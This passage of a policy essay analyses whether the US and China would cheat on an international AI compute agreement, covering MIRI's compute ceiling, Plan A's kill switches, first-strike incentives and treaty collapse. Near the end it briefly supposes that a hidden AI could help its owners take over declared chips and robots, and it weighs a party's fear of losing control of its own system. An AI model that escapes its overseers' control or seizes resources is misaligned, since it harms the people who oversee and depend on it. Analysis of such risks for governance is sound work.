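A cheat with 10,000 H100e could pass MIRI's ceiling within days but would gain little at first. Before any agreement, developers had already used several hundred times that much compute on individual models, so the cheat might spend years reaching capabilities that everyone else already had, which gives inspectors time. But better methods would let the cheat catch up sooner, and the declared developers wouldn't advance in the meantime.

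The pressure on a cheat also depends on who it is. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. That is plausible for a company or a middle power. But if the United States or China cheats, only the other is strong enough to punish it. The agreement therefore supports each country's efforts to check the other, instead of relying entirely on an international body.

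Plan A relies on a threat its planners call mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal broke down, the chips added after it would be destroyed, for example with kill switches that the rival controls, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The blogger Zvi calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It also resembles Fearon's way out, since each side limits a source of its own strength so that the other has less reason to fear it.

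A kill switch can deter a secret project by raising the penalty for getting caught. A rival can't install one on chips it doesn't know about, but it could disable the chips a government has declared. A government caught with 500,000 hidden H100e could lose a declared stock many times that size. The threat deters a government only if it believes its rival would use the switch, even though the rival would probably lose its own new chips in return.

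Plan A suggests putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this could make relations between the two sides less stable, because a government might be tempted to seize or sabotage the other's data centers, or to destroy them during a false alarm. He argues that nuclear deterrence is different because a state can protect enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

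How serious this is depends on whether striking first helps. In another part of Fearon's model, a large enough advantage from attacking first can leave no peaceful bargain that both sides would keep. If each government can still trigger its own kill switch after losing its chips, neither gains by striking first. But if a government could disable the rival's switch, or move its own chips out of reach, both would have reason to act first. Friedman's worry about false alarms remains in either case. Destroying chips does far less harm than bombing a country, so a government might do it on weaker evidence.

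Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed after years of building more chips, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never existed. It adds that a government could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the published methods that the agreement had banned. More countries and companies would also have enough chips and software to start a dangerous race. Forethought regards destroying compute as the solution, but this would remove only the chips, because nobody can destroy knowledge of the methods.

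An agreement could well collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American-Russian nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. That treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States left. MIRI's proposed halt would leave countries with less to race with if it broke down, but it would have to last longer without giving its members the benefits of better AI.

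*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it doesn't say how the parties would make decisions. They would need a way to judge suspected cheating, such as when a satellite finds a warehouse with too many cooling units and the host refuses to admit inspectors. Without an agreed procedure, each government would decide for itself whether this was a violation, while able to trigger the other's kill switch.

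### Whether the great powers would want to cheat

Some participants in the public discussion of Plan A doubt that there would be much cheating. They argue that Washington and Beijing would sign such a strict agreement only if both were truly afraid of AI, that a government with that fear wouldn't secretly build what it had just helped to ban, and that few others could hide 100,000 chips. One skeptic puts the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70 percent, and expects bombing to follow. This is a guess, but a government that believed it would have little reason to try, because with the earlier numbers, a 70 percent chance of discovery makes an attempt worthwhile only if the penalty is mild.

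Other participants reply that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to break the agreement, because each country would gain power over the other by having a system somewhat more capable than the agreement allowed. If both thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it slightly. The skeptics answer that states sometimes keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it.

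The model can include a party's fear of losing control of its own system as a reduction in the gain. Suppose the party expects a 5 percent chance of this, which it counts as a loss of 500. The gain from an undiscovered project falls from 100 to 70, and the party tries only if q is below about 0.30. If it expects a 20 percent chance, the gain becomes negative and it doesn't try. Fear therefore prevents cheating if even a small step past the limit seems very dangerous, but if the danger seems to rise slowly, a government may persuade itself that one more step is safe.

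The agreement's terms also affect how much each side could gain from a secret project. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would welcome Plan A because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A weaker party that gets a tie openly has less reason to seek one in secret. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their own proposal. That could make the stronger party more tempted to cheat than the weaker one.

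The uses of a hidden chip stock would also depend on the agreement. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would be tiny compared with the declared stock. But if they produced a better AI than anyone else had, that AI could help its owners take over some of the many declared chips and robots. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, the owners would have far less machinery to take over and would have to build their own factories or weapons where others could see them.

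New methods could eventually make any of these arrangements much harder to maintain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considers an agreement that keeps research secret from the public but places Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. If researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it, and either could use it without the other finding out. The agreement would last only if each government was so convinced of the danger that it refused to run such a system even while suspecting that the other already had.
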